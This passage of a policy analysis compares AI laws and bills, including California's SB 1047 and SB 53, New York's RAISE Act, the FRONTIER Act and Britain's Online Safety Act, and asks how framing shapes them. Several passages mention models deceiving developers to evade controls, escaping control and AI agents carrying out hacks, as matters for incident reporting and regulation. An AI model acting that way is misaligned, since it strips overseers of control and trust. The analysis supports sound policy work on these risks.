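| Measure and example | Most powerful models? | Before release or internal use? | Able to judge dangerous capabilities? |
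|---|---|---|---|
| Age checks (GUARD Act) | Only in companion chatbots | No | No |
| Content takedown (TAKE IT DOWN Act) | No, it covers platforms | No | No |
| Layoff reporting (Connecticut's SB 5) | No, it covers employers | No | No |
| Export controls (US chip rules) | Only abroad, by limiting chips | Yes, before training | Partly, since the Commerce Department also tests models |
| Audits for child safety (Adam's Law) | Only in companion chatbots | Partly, through risk assessments before release | No |
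| Audits for catastrophic risk (Illinois's SB 315) | Yes | Partly, by checking the developer's safety plan | Depends on the auditor |
| Liability (Hawley and Murphy's bill on hacking) | Yes, if they power agents that hack | No, though the threat of a lawsuit may encourage caution | A court could, with expert witnesses |
| Incident reporting (California's SB 53) | Yes | Covers internal use, but only after an incident | Partly |

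The two audit laws differ in how easily they could be broadened, so the label "audit" is little guide by itself. Legislators could extend Adam's Law to hacking by adding a sentence, but that would not teach auditors who know how chatbots talk to teenagers how to test for hacking. Legislators can change a law's coverage and timing by redrafting it, but expertise takes money and years to build. An advocate who expects to broaden a law later should therefore look most closely at who will enforce it.

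### What the Online Safety Act was extended to cover

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that rules on familiar harms build institutional capacity that governments can later use against catastrophic ones. They warn that reform may stall after shallow changes, and that the industry may fight back by calling the whole subject a moral panic. They think campaigners can avoid stalling only by treating each success as a reason to demand broader rules.

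Britain's Online Safety Act offers a test of how the frame shapes policy, because it has had time to develop. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, killed herself in November 2017 after seeing a lot of self-harm material on social media. Her father went public in January 2019, and the government published its plan for regulation that April. Officials had begun work on internet safety before she died, but her death gave the campaign a victim and turned attention from what users posted to what platforms recommended. A coroner found in 2022 that online content had contributed to her death, and Parliament passed the Act in 2023.

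The Act gave the job to Ofcom, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator. Companies must assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, protect children from harmful content and follow Ofcom's codes, or face large fines. In November 2024 Ofcom said the Act already covered some chatbots, such as those whose output users can share with one another. After the Grok scandal in January 2026, ministers moved to bring other chatbots under the rules on illegal content.

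A law that begins with a familiar harm can last and expand, which is half of what Trippenbach and colleagues claim. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal the Act, but Parliament kept it and ministers have continued to add to it.

The expansion does little to address catastrophic risk. The Act now covers some powerful models, but only through services that people in Britain can use. It covers content that amounts to some terrorism offences, including weapons training, so it could require a company to stop a chatbot from teaching a terrorist to make a weapon. It would not require the company to check whether a model used only internally could escape. Ofcom's expertise is in content and services. The AI Security Institute has specialists who can judge dangerous capabilities, but it cannot enforce the Act.

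The extensions covered more services and more kinds of content because Ofcom already regulated services and content. In 2024 ministers promised separate legislation on the most powerful models, but they had not introduced it by autumn 2026. Trippenbach and colleagues could reply that nobody made the deliberate effort they call for. That may be true, but nine years after Molly Russell's death, the best British example does not show the extension they hope for.

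### Four bills about catastrophe

Four state bills took the direct route, and their sponsors defended them openly as protection against catastrophe.

California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have a safety plan, yearly outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. These requirements went well beyond the annual reports Soares remembers. The eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress opposed it, arguing that it would hold back research and drive developers away.

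Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 but did not dismiss the danger. He objected that the bill's criteria depended on a model's size, when smaller models might prove as dangerous, and that it could give people false confidence. Earlier that month he had signed the two laws on election deepfakes that a judge later struck down.

Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended that developers disclose more and report incidents. Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, rewrote his next bill, SB 53, along those lines. SB 53 left out the earlier bill's audits, shutdown requirement and limit on releasing dangerous models. Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. The frame and the sponsor were the same for both bills, so the expert report and the weaker provisions seem to have changed the result.

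SB 53 also benefited from worry about a familiar harm. Blackburn's concern for children had helped defeat the federal ban on state AI laws that summer, so the bill's success was not due to the direct frame alone.

New York's RAISE Act began as a stronger bill that would have barred companies from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated it down towards California's SB 53 and signed it in December 2025, days after President Trump ordered a legal campaign against state AI laws. She argued for a common state standard partly because SB 53 already existed. New York's law still requires faster incident reporting, within 72 hours. California usually allows 15 days, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

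Illinois's SB 315, which followed in 2026, copied much of this design and restored the independent audits that California had dropped, but it did not set up auditor licensing. By then Illinois legislators could point to two working models and did not have to win the whole argument about catastrophe again.

These laws do better on the three questions than most laws about familiar harms, but they require fairly little. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its own safety plan and follow it. Adam's Law requires independent audits and sets default time limits for children. In California, the direct frame therefore produced a law that covers the right models, but its duties are weaker than those the familiar frame produced on a narrower subject.

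The states' definition of an incident also has a gap. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a loss of control generally counts only if it causes actual harm, though a model that deceives its developer to evade controls can count even if it causes none. A model that escaped control without causing harm might never be reported, although regulators could learn most from that kind of warning.

### The Great American AI Act

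Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act proposed making the main frontier rules of California, New York and Illinois national in return for a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, nearly seven times its current budget. The money would have helped with the question of expertise.

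People concerned about familiar harms would have lost some protections. According to Trahan's office, the laws the draft would override include a California law that makes developers summarise their training data and part of another that requires watermarks on AI-generated media. The pause letter and its critics had both asked for ways to identify synthetic media, but the draft offered only voluntary standards. Laws on how companies deploy AI would have survived, but deployment is hard to separate from training. For example, a rule against chatbots flattering children might require a company to change how it trains the chatbot.

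Supporters and opponents both used familiar frames. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican supporter, warned against "falling behind China" and promised that states could still protect children, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. The AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, rejected any limit on states' power to protect working people. In a letter that Broadband Breakfast quotes, 203 state legislators warned that companies would "weaponize" the clause in court.

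The draft's path through Congress shows how committee jurisdictions divide an issue. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft's 269 pages covered so many subjects that up to eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over it. The sponsors split it into 11 bills. Those on research and education went to the Science Committee, which approved them in July. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles consumer protection. None of the bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

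The FRONTIER Act is stronger than the June draft in some ways. It counts loss of control as a reportable incident and restores deception by a model, which the draft had omitted. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, with renewal only on a new finding. Of the measures discussed here, this power best addresses the question about timing.

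The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed private organisation to assess their precautions continuously. The organisation would decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That standard leaves much to judgement, because it would have to weigh medical advances or profits against a small and uncertain chance of mass death. Loi and colleagues objected to calculations of this kind.

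Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had advertised against Trahan's draft, objected that the market for these assessors would take years to develop while preemption would begin at once. It also pointed out that the three-year limit on preemption was gone and that developers would still decide whether to release a dangerous model. The emergency power only partly addresses the last objection, because the government would have to notice the danger in time.

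In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. As of 1 December he had not agreed to Trahan's November outline, and Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text of her revised bill was still unpublished. The bills face the same January deadline as the GUARD Act.

Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. A special panel could consider children, jobs and loss of control together, while the existing committees would probably keep handling them separately.

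The nation's governors recommended a similar division in November, with the federal government handling national and international risks and states protecting consumers, workers and children, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. If Congress accepted that division, a state campaign about children would be less likely to produce a rule on catastrophe, because the state could no longer write one.

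### Whether lobbying and events explain more

A sceptic could argue that frames matter much less than money, power and news. The best evidence for this view is the two California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. They had the same author, governor and main argument, but SB 1047 was vetoed and SB 53 became law, so the frame can't explain the difference. SB 53 required less, and the industry fought it less fiercely.

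Opponents have also defeated bills with very different frames. Utah's HB 286, which combined child safety and catastrophic risk, failed after the White House objected. Colorado's 2024 AI Act was mainly about discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, and in May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that relies on notifying the people affected. The privacy group EPIC told Broadband Breakfast that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

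Industry does not always win, however. The Computer and Communications Industry Association asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, the state's broad AI law, but he signed it. Technology companies also lost the 2025 Senate vote on state AI laws.

Lobbying by opponents seems to affect how strict a rule is more than what it is about. Negotiators removed the RAISE Act's limit on releasing dangerous models, but the law still covers the developers of the most powerful ones. In 2025, California legislators dropped the audit from Common Sense Media's bill, but the bill was still meant to protect children.

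Events can likewise prompt action without determining which policy is chosen. The Grok scandal forced British ministers to act, but it was not why they chose content rules over tests of models. They already had a content regulator. Attacks by AI agents prompted American legislators to propose lawsuits, technical standards and compulsory shutdown switches, which suggests that the same kind of event can lead to very different policies.

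The choice of policy may also shape the frame. A legislator who already wants audits may argue for them by citing whichever victims make audits popular, which probably explains some safety groups' interest in children. Researchers could test the direction of influence by finding bills whose sponsors changed their public argument and checking whether the committee handling them and the main duties they imposed changed afterwards.

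In these cases, the sceptic is probably right about whether a bill passes and how much it requires, but less convincing about what it covers. Legislators responding to an emergency often start from existing text, and the FRONTIER Act shows how long wording from earlier bills can last. Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations appeared in SB 1047, and its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows the one in SB 53, including the danger that a model will evade its developer's control. Congress could not have copied that clause from the laws about deepfakes, children or layoffs, because none of them contained it.
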